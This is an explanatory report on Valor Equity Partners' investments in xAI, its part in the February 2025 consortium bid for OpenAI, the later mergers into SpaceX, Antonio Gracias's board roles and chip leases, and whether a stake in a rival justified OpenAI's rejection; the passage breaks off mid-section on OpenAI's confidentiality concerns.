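# Valor Equity Partners' investments in xAI and the rival-company question in the 2025 bid for OpenAI

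## Who was bidding for OpenAI in February 2025, and for what?

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the charity that controlled the maker of ChatGPT. The bidders included xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, and Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that already held shares in xAI. OpenAI had not invited the offer, and its board rejected it four days later.

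Valor Equity Partners is the investment firm of Antonio Gracias, who has long ties to Musk. It invests through several funds, so most of the money belongs to the people and institutions that invest in those funds. Valor invested in xAI in 2024 and joined the bid under the name Valor Management LLC.

xAI makes the Grok models, which compete with ChatGPT. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada in March 2023 and announced it that July, as OpenAI (2025) recounted in the counterclaims it later filed against him and xAI. The company grew fast. In three months it built Colossus, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and not long before the bid it raised $6 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, according to the unnamed sources in a Reuters report, The Star's *Elon Musk-led group makes US$97.4bil bid for control of OpenAI*.

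Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Musk left its board in February 2018, and Altman went on to become chief executive. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought it hundreds of millions of users. Investors valued the business at $157 billion in October 2024 and were discussing $300 billion when the bid arrived. (By November 2026 the reported figure was $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.)

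### What the nonprofit controlled

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that research on the scale they wanted would cost billions of dollars, more than donors would give. They created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors, but the charity's board governed it and bound it to the charity's mission. Investors and employees received shares in the subsidiary's profits up to a fixed return, and anything above that went to the charity. The charity's control of the business and its claim on profits above the caps were therefore both valuable.

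In autumn 2024, the public learned that OpenAI might change this arrangement. Under the plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a public purpose written into its charter, and the nonprofit would swap its claim on profits for shares. OpenAI gave money as the reason. Its competitors could offer conventional equity to investors and recruits, and some of its recent investors had insisted on terms that would let them take their money back with interest if the structure did not change. In the October 2024 funding round, the company pledged to finish the change by late 2026, according to *Unsolicited offer complicates Sam Altman’s plans to convert OpenAI to a for-profit company* (Toonkel and Jin, Wall Street Journal, 2025).

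When the bid arrived, nobody had yet decided how many shares in the new company the charity would receive in the swap for its position, as Fortune (2025) noted. Legal experts expected regulators to scrutinize the valuation because the assets belonged to a charity. Musk and other critics believed that OpenAI would set the figure too low; OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would receive full value. On 7 January 2025, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to open the charity's assets to bidding, so that a market would set the price.

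A higher value for the nonprofit's position would leave OpenAI's other shareholders with a smaller portion of the company, because the nonprofit would receive more shares. If its position were worth the $97.375 billion that the bidders offered, shares of that value would make up about 62 percent of the company at its October 2024 valuation, or about 32 percent at the $300 billion valuation that OpenAI was discussing with SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. The comparison is rough, because the bid price covered control as well as the claim on profits, but it shows how Toonkel and Jin could write that whoever ran the nonprofit might end up with a controlling stake in the new OpenAI.

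The bid could affect OpenAI even if the board rejected it. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Reuters that because of the bid, OpenAI would have to justify valuing the nonprofit's interests below Musk's offer.

### The letter of intent

Toberoff emailed the offer, a four-page letter of intent, to the ten members of OpenAI's board, including Altman. The letter became public two days later, when OpenAI's lawyers filed it in the California federal court already hearing Musk's lawsuit against the company.

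Toberoff (2025), writing on behalf of the bidders, proposed to buy "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc. for approximately $97.375 billion. The charity's main asset was its control of its for-profit companies, and the price assumed that OpenAI's public statements about its "ownership and complete control" of them were true. The buyers would have taken over that control, and with it the AI laboratory. The charity would have been very rich but would have held cash instead of an AI business, as Piedmont Exedra's *Elon Musk’s $97 billion offer for OpenAI’s assets lands in Oakland federal court* also pointed out.

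The bidders expected to pay the whole price in cash and promised that the deal would not depend on third-party loans. They attached no proof that they had the money. According to the letter, they based the price on OpenAI's past financial results and on "projections for the Company available to Buyer to date". OpenAI disputed this, saying it had never published projections or given any to Musk or the other named investors. It alleged that the figure was a joke, a reference to a character called 974 Praf in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. The price was provisional, and the final amount would depend on negotiation and on what the bidders found when they inspected the company.

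That inspection takes up much of the letter. By countersigning, OpenAI would have agreed to give the bidders and their representatives:

- access to its assets, facilities, equipment, books and records, on reasonable notice and during business hours
- access to particular members of staff, on reasonable request
- a complete legal, financial and tax review, including an audit, that extended to the for-profit companies
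- a detailed review of its financial projections, with a focus on what drove the growth of its revenue and earnings
- detailed discussions with its management

Buyers of companies routinely ask for such things, and the letter calls the process "customary". But OpenAI would have had to open its books first, and the bidders would have owed nothing until both sides had negotiated and signed a separate, definitive agreement. The bidders could also walk away if, in their "sole discretion", the inspection did not satisfy them. The letter contains no confidentiality clause and no term that would have kept xAI's staff from seeing what the inspection found. The parties might have added such protections later, as companies often do in a separate agreement, but the letter did not promise OpenAI's board any.

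According to OpenAI's account of a CNBC interview, Ron Baron, whose firm was one of the bidders, suggested that the purpose of the bid, as somebody had pitched it to him, was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. That account comes from the opposing side in a lawsuit, and Baron also admitted he had not followed the project closely.

The offer was to expire on 10 May 2025, or sooner if the parties signed a definitive agreement, if they agreed in writing to drop the matter, or if OpenAI declined in writing. The bidders expected to complete the purchase within thirty days of finishing the inspection, if it went well.

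Musk said in a statement, which Toberoff gave to the press, that he wanted OpenAI to return to being an open-source and "safety-focused force for good". Toberoff added that the charity deserved fair compensation for giving up control of its technology, and that the investors would match or exceed any higher bid. The letter covers price, inspection and procedure, and contains no commitment to open-source releases or safety.

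### The consortium

The letter names seven bidders: X.AI Corp. (the legal name of xAI), Baron Capital Group, Valor Management LLC, Atreides Management, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital Management and Eight Partners VC. Vy Fund III belongs to Vy Capital. Emanuel Capital Management is the investment fund of Ari Emanuel, then chief executive of the entertainment company Endeavor. Eight Partners VC is 8VC, the venture capital firm of Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir. Toberoff also wrote that he was acting for "others", whom he did not identify. When OpenAI's lawyers later sought documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, the company told the court that it "did not join Musk's bid", as Fortune (2025) reported.

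The list of buyers does not name Musk, though he ran the first company on it. *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI bid* (Mathews, 2025) reports that he signed the letter. Toberoff is named at the end as the sender, above four signature blocks marked only "Buyer". The printed text does not identify anyone who signed for Valor.

Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in April 2026 that he had called each of the investors to ask whether they would join the bid. He said Musk and his circle had long relationships with them. OpenAI called them "close confederates" of Musk and alleged that some held large stakes in companies he had founded, including Tesla and SpaceX.

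xAI might also have been more than a source of money. Toonkel and Jin reported in the Journal that it "could merge with OpenAI following a deal". They did not attribute that sentence to a named person, other outlets repeated it on the Journal's authority, and the letter contains no mention of a merger; it leaves the structure of the transaction for later. The possibility matters for Valor all the same. A merger could have turned its xAI shares into a stake in the combined company, on top of anything it bought through the bid.

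The amount Valor pledged is unknown. The letter gives only a total, and neither the press reports of the bid nor OpenAI's counterclaims include a figure for Valor. The only individual commitment in those documents is Baron's. According to OpenAI, he said on CNBC that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price.

Birchall's testimony suggests that the investors may not have discussed individual amounts at the start. He told the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, that the only figure he mentioned when he called them was the total, and that lawyers took over from there, according to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*. She found it hard to see how he could have helped raise such a sum and remember so little. The next day she said she would strike his testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it, MLex reported. His account is therefore weak evidence,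 and it doesn't cover what Valor may have agreed with the lawyers afterwards. Valor's name on the letter shows that it supported the offer, but not that it had set money aside.

### The refusals

Altman answered within hours on X, which Musk had bought for $44 billion in 2022, when it was called Twitter. He declined and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the bid (Clark and Metz, 2025, *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*). The next day he repeated in interviews that OpenAI was not for sale, and he also rejected the offer in front of his staff, according to Fortune (2025).

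Toberoff had addressed the offer to the board, so Altman's posts did not settle the matter. The directors commissioned legal and financial analyses of the terms and took briefings from senior employees. While they deliberated, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion to a for-profit. On 14 February the board unanimously rejected the bid. Bret Taylor, its chairman, announced the decision in a statement that described the bid as Musk's attempt "to disrupt his competition" (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*).

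Taylor commented on the buyers but didn't address the price. A direct competitor and some of its shareholders, including Valor, were seeking control of OpenAI, which raises the question of whether this justified rejecting the bid.

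## How much of xAI did Valor buy, and what did the stake become?

Neither Valor nor xAI appears to have published how much of xAI Valor owned. Valor bought shares in two funding rounds in 2024, each time alongside many other investors. After the 2025 bid for OpenAI, two mergers turned those shares into stock in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in which Valor had been investing since 2008. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, Valor's funds held about $68 billion of its shares at the offering price. Most of that probably came from the older SpaceX investments rather than from xAI.

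### The two rounds of 2024

xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 by selling new shares in its Series B funding round. The Associated Press's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024) lists Valor among the investors, with Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Fidelity, Vy Capital and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal. Musk wrote on X that the company's pre-money valuation, its value before the investment, was $18 billion. Adding the new money gives a post-money valuation of $24 billion, the figure in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6B at $24B valuation* (2024). The investors in the round together received a quarter of the company, so each $100 million bought about 0.42 percent.

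Backers of Musk's other ventures, including X and SpaceX, had first refusal on the round, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI*, a Financial Times story in The Irish Times. One participant said that investors who had raised questions about problems at those ventures were shut out. Valor had helped finance the Twitter purchase in 2022 and had owned SpaceX shares for years, so it was well placed to invest.

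The Series C raised another $6 billion on 23 December 2024. The announcement by xAI (2024) lists Valor among twelve financial investors, in alphabetical order, and adds the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Neither this announcement nor the press reports on the Series B identify a lead investor, the one who negotiates the price and usually puts in the most money. There is therefore no good evidence that Valor led either round, and the amounts it invested remain undisclosed.

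xAI did not announce a valuation for the Series C. Press figures ran from $40 billion, in the Reuters report in The Star, to $50 billion. Confusion between pre-money and post-money valuations could explain up to $6 billion of that gap, since that is how much the round raised. The rest may reflect changes during the negotiations, because reporters were relying on unnamed sources and not on a published price.

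The press also reported that only earlier backers could join the Series C. The published investor lists are not enough to confirm or disprove this. Six of the twelve financial investors appear in reports of the Series B, but the other six, including BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and the Qatar Investment Authority, do not. The Series B lists were incomplete, so some of those six may have invested in May without publicity. The rule would not have affected Valor, which had already bought shares in the Series B.

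If $40 billion and $50 billion were both post-money valuations, the Series C investors bought between 12 and 15 percent of xAI, and the new shares reduced the Series B investors' quarter to about 22 percent. Investors in the two rounds would then have owned a little over a third of the company between them. Valor was one of more than a dozen such investors, so it most likely held a few percent when it joined the bid in February 2025, though an unusually large investment could have bought more. Its Series B shares had also risen in value by perhaps 40 to 80 percent since May. Valor therefore had a financial interest in xAI's success, but it probably wasn't one of the company's dominant owners.

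### The merger with X

On 28 March 2025, six weeks after OpenAI's board rejected the bid, xAI merged with X. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of the registration statement it filed before going public, describes the merger as a share exchange. A new parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., acquired both X and the original X.AI Corp. by giving their shareholders its own stock.

Valor had money in both X and xAI. *It pays to be Elon Musk's friend as SpaceX goes public*, a New York Times article by Schleifer, recounts that Gracias was closely involved in arranging the financing for the Twitter purchase. In the merger, any X shares that Valor still held became xAI shares, so its stake in xAI could grow without a new investment. When Valor joined the bid, before the merger, its interest in X was not yet a stake in an AI company competing with OpenAI, although X already supplied Grok with users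 and data.

By May 2026, equity investors in the Twitter purchase stood to almost triple their money through the successive mergers, a return of nearly 200 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026).

### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

xAI raised about $20 billion more in its Series E in January 2026. The size of any investment by Valor in that round is not public. TaxProf Blog (2026) discusses two other investments that may have belonged to the same round: $2 billion from Tesla and $3 billion from Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The Wall Street Journal had put xAI's value at $230 billion in November, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. If that figure already included the new money, the whole $20 billion bought less than 9 percent of the company. Each dollar bought far less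 of xAI than it had in 2024.

The investors in that round held xAI shares only briefly. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought the company in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to an unnamed source quoted by Pakistan Today (2026). xAI's shareholders therefore received about a fifth of the combined business. Valor already owned SpaceX stock, so it was a shareholder on both sides of the deal.

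The exchange ratio was 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. Some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash instead, which implies a price of about $527 for a SpaceX share. In May SpaceX split every share into five, and in June it sold shares to the public at $135 each. One xAI share went through these steps:

| Date | Event | One xAI share became | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | 0.1433 of a SpaceX share | about $75.50 |
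| 4 May 2026 | Five-for-one split | 0.7165 of a SpaceX share | unchanged by the split |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX lists at $135 | 0.7165 of a SpaceX share | about $96.70 |

An investor who kept the stock therefore gained about 28 percent between the merger and the listing. The table starts with shares in the company that the X merger created. Any shares that Valor bought in 2024 were first exchanged in March 2025, on separate terms.

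xAI's valuation rose about tenfold, from $24 billion to $250 billion, but the value of each of Valor's Series B shares rose by less. Part of the increase in valuation came from absorbing X and from new investors' cash, and xAI issued new shares in return for both.

### What the SpaceX holding was worth

The ownership table that SpaceX published in June 2026 attributes 503,414,530 Class A shares to Gracias, held through thirty Valor entities. The shares were worth about $68 billion at the offering price of $135 given in Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026).

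Valor's entities held 7.3 percent of SpaceX's Class A shares before the offering and 6.7 percent afterwards. SpaceX also has about 5.7 billion Class B shares, most of them Musk's, which carry the same economic rights. Counting both classes, Valor's entities held about 4 percent of the shares before the offering and 3.85 percent afterwards. Each Class B share has ten votes to a Class A share's one, so Valor had about 0.8 percent of the votes.

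Some of the larger press estimates seem to come from mixing up the first two percentages. JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* (2026) put Gracias's expected fortune at $90 billion to $140 billion and described the holding as roughly 7.3 percent "of the company". That share of all of SpaceX would be worth $128 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion and $146 billion at $2 trillion, close to the upper end of the range. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Ally Gracias Stands to Make Billions Off SpaceX IPO* (2026) also began with "a 7.3% stake in SpaceX". A day later, Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) gave the figure as a "4% economic stake". Schleifer's own calculation of $65 billion, or 3.7 percent of the company, is close to the result from the share count.

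A higher figure can also be right if it uses a later share price. Vested Finance's *SpaceX Made Valor Nearly $100 Billion* valued a holding of about 4 percent at close to $97 billion shortly after the listing, which would require a price of around $193 a share. Tech Times reported a much lower valuation from the research firm Morningstar, which put all of SpaceX at $780 billion. At that value, Valor's shares would have been worth about $30 billion.

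None of these sums is Gracias's personal fortune. Under American securities rules, a person who can vote or sell shares is their beneficial owner, even if most of the gains belong to someone else. Gracias disclaims ownership of the Valor entities' shares beyond his own financial interest in them. In May 2026 he called his personal stake in the funds "large".

In earlier depositions for a case about Musk's pay at Tesla, Gracias said that Valor keeps 20 percent of the profits it makes for investors in the main funds that hold SpaceX stock, and that he receives about half of that, Schleifer reported. Gracias therefore gets about 10 percent of those profits. If the same terms covered the entire holding, his share would be $6 billion or $7 billion at the offering price, not counting any return on his own money in the funds. The vehicles that hold xAI shares may have different terms.

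In September 2026, Valor distributed 8.5 percent of its SpaceX shares to its own investors and kept more than 460 million, according to 24matins' *SpaceX évite un afflux massif d’actions sur le marché* (2026), which cited a regulatory filing. These numbers are consistent with the June holding, since 8.5 percent of it is about 43 million shares, which leaves just under 461 million. The article's value of $8.5 billion for the transfer is less plausible because it implies a price of about $199 a share. At $135, the shares would be worth $5.8 billion. Valor avoided putting a large block on the market by distributing the shares instead of selling them, and its investors may have gained a tax advantage.

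### How much of it came from xAI

SpaceX breaks down the 503 million shares by the entity that holds them, but not by how each entity acquired them. The two entities with "AI" in their names, VG AI Holdings and VSV II XAI Holdings, together held 1,981,080 shares, worth about $267 million at the offering price, or 0.4 percent of Valor's total. Five others with "Space" in their names held 37 percent. The remaining shares, more than 60 percent, belonged to general funds and to vehicles whose names, such as VGX 1.0, reveal little about what they originally bought. Some of those could also hold shares that began as xAI or X stock, so $267 million probably understates the xAI portion.

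The merger terms allow a check on larger figures. They valued xAI at $250 billion, or $75.46 a share, which implies about 3.3 billion xAI shares. Those became roughly 2.4 billion SpaceX shares after the split. Each 1 percent of xAI that Valor owned at the merger would have become about 24 million SpaceX shares, worth $3.2 billion at the offering price. For xAI to account for half of Valor's holding, Valor would have needed to own more than 10 percent of xAI.

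That seems unlikely. The investors in both 2024 rounds together owned a little over a third of xAI before the X merger, and the merger and later rounds diluted that share. Valor would have needed well over a quarter of their combined stake, unless it acquired a great deal through X or in later rounds. Its SpaceX investments, by contrast, go back to $25 million in 2008, and Gracias estimated that they had reached $400 million to $500 million by 2021, when SpaceX was worth far less than at its listing. If Valor owned 1 to 3 percent of xAI at the merger, which would fit an ordinary part in the 2024 rounds, that stake became $3 billion to $10 billion of SpaceX stock.

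## What does Antonio Gracias do around xAI?

Antonio Gracias finances xAI but has no known position there. Between October 2025 and April 2026, his firm, which already owned shares in xAI, signed three leases under which an xAI subsidiary will pay it $20.2 billion for computing equipment. The first lease came eight months after the 2025 bid for OpenAI. Gracias is also a director of SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, so he helps oversee a company that owes his firm billions of dollars.

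### His posts

Gracias founded Valor, and since 2001 he has been chief executive and chief investment officer of Valor Management, the entity that joined the bid. The firm manages more than $55 billion. He sat on Tesla's board from 2007 to 2021, including eight years as lead independent director, and has been a director of SpaceX since October 2010. In May 2026 he joined the boards of two more Musk companies, Neuralink and The Boring Company. Gracias and Musk are also close friends. *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gracias lent Musk $1 million when Tesla was near bankruptcy.

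Gracias's biography in SpaceX's prospectus doesn't list a seat on xAI's board, which is fairly good evidence that he never had one. The biography is detailed enough to include an advisory board at Georgetown University and a pharmaceutical company whose board he left in 2017, and Musk's entry in the same document mentions Musk's seat at xAI. Roytburg's list of the Musk companies that Gracias has helped to direct doesn't include xAI either. Gracias may still have had influence there as an investor and a friend.

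In 2025 Gracias also worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's cost-cutting project in the federal government. He resigned that July amid scrutiny over his managing $2 billion of public pension money while working there.

When SpaceX prepared to go public, its board did not include Gracias among the five directors it classed as independent. The company did not explain why, but its payments to Valor would have made it hard to call him independent. He was still due to join the committee that oversees executives' pay and nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires every member of such a committee to be independent, but it exempts companies in which one person controls most of the votes, as Musk does at SpaceX. Gracias was also to hold one of the board seats that Class B shareholders fill. Musk controls more than 90 percent of those shares, so he can decide on his own whether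 Gracias keeps the seat.

### Raising money for xAI

Little is publicly known about Gracias's part in xAI's fundraising beyond Valor's own share purchases and the leases. In July 2025 the press reported that Valor was in talks with lenders to raise $12 billion for Nvidia chips, which xAI would rent. The leases later confirmed the substance of those reports.

There is no comparable confirmation that Gracias recruited other investors for xAI's 2024 share sales. He helped arrange the money for the Twitter purchase, so he may well have done the same for xAI, but private fundraising leaves little public record.

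### How the chip leases work

Valor runs this business through a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure. The fund raises part of its money as equity from investors and borrows the rest. It buys Nvidia processors and related equipment and rents them to CTC, an xAI subsidiary. CTC pays the rent and the running costs, such as maintenance and insurance. The fund repays its lenders out of the rent, and the remainder goes to its investors and to Valor. xAI can use the chips without paying the full price upfront or selling more of its own shares.

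In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for a $5.4 billion purchase by Valor's fund. That is less than half of the $12 billion in the July reports, but it was only one part of a larger programme. CTC signed three leases:

| Lease | Signed | Total payments | Amount financed | Owner of xAI at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 October 2025, amended 10 November | $6,986 million | about $5.3 billion (estimate) | its own shareholders |
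| Second | January 2026, amended 18 February | $6,633 million | $5,365 million | its own shareholders; SpaceX by the time of the amendment |
| Third | 24 April 2026 | $6,587 million | not yet in the accounts to March 2026 | SpaceX |

The first lease is estimated at about $5.3 billion, which is the $4.5 billion CTC still owed at the end of 2025 plus the $885 million it had paid, minus $66 million of interest. Apollo's $5.4 billion figure could therefore refer to either of the first two leases. If the third is similar in size, Valor's fund has financed about $16 billion of equipment, more than the press expected in July 2025.

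SpaceX's subsidiaries paid Valor $885 million in 2025 and $1,917 million from January through April 2026, or $2.8 billion in all. Roytburg's figure for 2026 is lower, at $857 million, because it covers only January and February. The third lease runs for five years. If the first two also run for five years, equal monthly payments would have come to little more than $1 billion by the end of April, so the leases probably require large payments at the start.

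If CTC fails to pay, SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries must pay instead. For the first lease, in October 2025, the guarantor was X.AI Corp., itself part of xAI, and it covered only some of CTC's obligations. SpaceX did not own xAI then. Roytburg took the guarantee as a sign that xAI could not get such financing on its own credit and needed its parent company's backing, which can't be right for that lease. Roytburg's description of xAI as an expensive borrower is better supported, since xAI paid 12.5 percent on the secured notes it issued in June 2025.

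### Why the accounts show a loan

SpaceX records the first two leases as failed sale-leasebacks. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back from the buyer. American accounting rules recognise the sale only if control of the equipment passes to the buyer. Control does not pass if the rental is a finance lease, such as one that lasts most of the equipment's useful life, because the seller then keeps nearly all the benefit of owning it.

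Because SpaceX concluded that CTC's leases would have been finance leases, it keeps the chips among its own assets, counts the money from Valor as a loan, and splits CTC's payments into interest and repayment. At the end of March 2026 the loan was $9.0 billion, about 30 percent of SpaceX's total debt and finance leases. It had cost $186 million in interest in three months.

Under the accounting, the arrangement is also more complicated than Valor buying chips from Nvidia and renting them out. SpaceX describes the equipment as CTC's own before the transaction, so CTC had either bought it already or had enough control over it for the accounting rules to treat CTC as the seller.

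Roytburg wrote that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, "refused" to treat the deals as normal leases and forced the company to record the debt. PwC's published report does not support this. PwC approved the accounts and drew attention to the related-party transactions in a single sentence. The only subject it discussed at length was how SpaceX estimates the cost of long contracts. In the notes to the accounts, SpaceX presents the treatment as its own. The two may have disagreed in private, but Roytburg cites no source for a dispute and elsewhere writes only that it "appears" to have happened.

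Roytburg also suggested that ordinary lease treatment would have kept the financing off SpaceX's balance sheet. But current US accounting rules require companies to include nearly all leases longer than a year on their balance sheets, and SpaceX reported $1.6 billion in operating lease liabilities at the end of 2025. With ordinary lease treatment, Valor's leases would probably have appeared as lease liabilities instead of debt.

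### Criticism of the terms

In Roytburg's article, two specialists criticised the leases. Nell Minow, who chairs the corporate governance firm ValueEdge Advisors, called them "deeply troubling" and the worst related-party deal she had seen in four decades of work.

Robert Willens, an accounting and tax expert at Columbia Business School, pointed out that SpaceX did not assure investors that the Valor leases were at arm's length, meaning on terms no worse than an unrelated party would have offered. Companies that do business with insiders usually give this assurance, and SpaceX gave it about its own agreements with Tesla. If the rent is too high, Willens said, the excess could be a "disguised dividend" for Gracias.

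The missing sentence is weaker evidence than it first seems, because SpaceX gave the assurance only for its own agreements with Tesla. It gave none for xAI's agreements with Tesla, under which xAI bought $506 million of goods and services in 2025, or for the property xAI rents from a company Musk owns. SpaceX may not have wanted to vouch for terms xAI negotiated before the merger, but that does not explain the omission for the third Valor lease, which CTC signed almost three months after SpaceX bought xAI.

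Even an inflated rent would not give Gracias anything close to $20 billion, because most of the payments cover the cost of the equipment. On the first two leases, the payments exceed the amount financed by about $2.9 billion, and the fund has to pay its lenders' interest out of that. Valor's fees and its share of any profit are not public. It is also unclear who keeps the chips when the leases end, or what they would be worth by then.

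Valor's investors also take a risk in return for their profit. AI chips lose value as faster ones appear, and a fund left with used chips and no tenant might be unable to repay its lenders. xAI was a risky tenant when CTC signed the first lease. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

The merger put a much stronger company behind the rent. SpaceX held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). This benefited Valor's fund, at least if SpaceX itself, rather than a subsidiary, guarantees the leases.

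Minow and Willens also objected that SpaceX did not disclose whether Gracias recused himself from the board's decisions on the leases. His recusal matters most for the third lease and the February amendment to the second. CTC entered into the first two leases before SpaceX owned CTC, so if any board approved them at the time, it was presumably xAI's board, on which Gracias has no known seat. By April 2026, he was a director of the parent company, SpaceX. SpaceX has not disclosed whether its board voted on the third lease or, if it did, whether Gracias took part.

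SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy on related-party transactions when it went public in June 2026, after CTC had signed all three leases. The policy covers deals above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or a large shareholder has a material interest. The audit committee must approve or reject each deal, and a member with an interest in it cannot join the discussion or vote. Gracias was not expected to be on the committee. The policy is an improvement, but SpaceX's description of it includes no arm's-length test and no promise to review the existing leases.

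Neither Valor nor SpaceX responded to Roytburg's request for comment. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* also reports that Valor did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### A later lease for comparison

SpaceX has since arranged a much larger chip lease with a different lessor. In October 2026 it announced a $40 billion deal with private credit firms and called it the largest-ever committed financing for such chips (Miller, 2026, *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*). It signed the lease on 1 December with an entity managed by an Apollo affiliate. The entity will buy up to $51.3 billion of equipment (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*). SpaceX pays 15 percent of the cost of each batch in advance and the rest in quarterly instalments of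 one-nineteenth, with interest at about 8.28 percent a year.

Apollo had helped finance Valor's fund in January. In the new deal, an entity that Apollo manages takes the position that Valor's fund has in the earlier leases. No one from Apollo sits on SpaceX's board, so the interest rate gives a rough idea of what an outsider would charge.

If CTC pays in equal monthly amounts over five years, the first Valor lease costs about 11 percent a year and the second about 9 percent. Large early payments would make the true rates higher, because CTC would pay the same total charge for the use of less money. Both leases look more expensive than the December one, but not by enough to prove favouritism. xAI was paying 12.5 percent on its notes a few months before the first lease, and it still had no parent company to support it when it agreed to the second.

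The third lease would be a better test, because by then SpaceX owned CTC and had borrowed $20 billion from banks, in March, at an effective rate of 4.58 percent. A five-year lease on fast-ageing equipment would normally cost more than that short-term loan. But the third lease's rate can't be estimated without the amount financed, and the accounts in SpaceX's prospectus end in March, before CTC signed the lease.

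## Was a stake in a rival a good reason to refuse the bid?

OpenAI's board had good reason to distrust a bid from a competitor, but that reason applied much more to xAI than to Valor, which owned only a minority of xAI's shares. The board also did not need that reason to refuse, because a charity is generally free to keep its main asset.

The bidders' interest in xAI could have caused harm in three ways. They might have profited from slowing OpenAI down. Inspecting OpenAI's books might have revealed its secrets to xAI. And if they had merged the two companies, the industry would have lost a competitor.

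OpenAI's leaders complained mostly about being slowed down. Ghaffary and Metz reported that Altman called the bid a competitor's tactic to "slow us down", and Taylor made the same complaint in a statement for the board. Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for the board, said it was "not up to a competitor" to decide what served OpenAI's mission.

All three were talking about Musk, and none of these statements mentions Valor. In its counterclaims, OpenAI named Valor as one of the bidders but made no separate allegation against it. It described the investors collectively as friends of Musk whose fortunes depended on his companies, and gave Tesla, SpaceX, The Boring Company, X and Neuralink as examples. It did not list xAI, so it was accusing the investors of loyalty to Musk, not of owning part of a rival.

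### Who gains from a delay?

A bid can slow a company down even if it fails. OpenAI alleged that this one arrived while it was raising money and could frighten investors or make them demand better terms. The company also had to pay advisers and use employees' time to evaluate the offer. Its staff knew that Musk had cut about 80 percent of Twitter's workforce within six months of buying it. xAI's shareholders stood to gain if OpenAI lost ground for these reasons, and a failed bid would have cost them little.

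If the bid had succeeded, the new owners could have slowed OpenAI more directly, for example by postponing a model or moving researchers to xAI. But as part-owners of OpenAI, they would have shared in its losses. Whether a delay paid off for an investor would have depended on how much of each company it owned.

Suppose a delay costs the target company $10 billion and earns its rival $4 billion. An investor who owns 5 percent of the rival and 1 percent of the target gains $200 million on the rival and loses $100 million on the target. The investor comes out $100 million ahead, even though the two companies together lose $6 billion.

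| Share of rival | Share of target | Gain on rival | Loss on target | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | $0.2 billion | none | $0.2 billion gain |
| 5% | 1% | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion gain |
| 5% | 5% | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion loss |
| 100% | 100% | $4 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion loss |

With these invented figures, the investor profits from the delay if its percentage of the rival is more than two and a half times its percentage of the target. If Valor had 2 percent of xAI, it would have lost money on the delay only with a stake of more than 0.8 percent in OpenAI. A 0.8 percent stake was worth about $1.3 billion at OpenAI's October 2024 valuation. The size of Valor's pledge is unknown, so it could have been above or below that amount.

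But an investor's motive to slow OpenAI down is dangerous only if the investor can act on it. A firm with a few percent of xAI and a small part of the consortium probably could not have ordered OpenAI to delay anything. Musk, who ran xAI and led the bid, might have been able to.

Someone who owned all of both companies would have no reason to cause the delay, since it would cost them $6 billion. But they would be tempted to stop the companies from competing. They could raise the prices of both chatbots, or close one and keep most of its customers.

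The consortium was offering to buy control of OpenAI, but Microsoft, other investors and employees would have kept their claims on the profits. The buyers could therefore have made decisions for the whole company while others bore part of the cost.

### OpenAI's secrets

xAI could have learned a great deal from the inspection even if no sale had followed. OpenAI did not develop this objection in its counterclaims. It came closest when it quoted Baron's remark about getting "behind the wall", and when it described an earlier dispute over documents.

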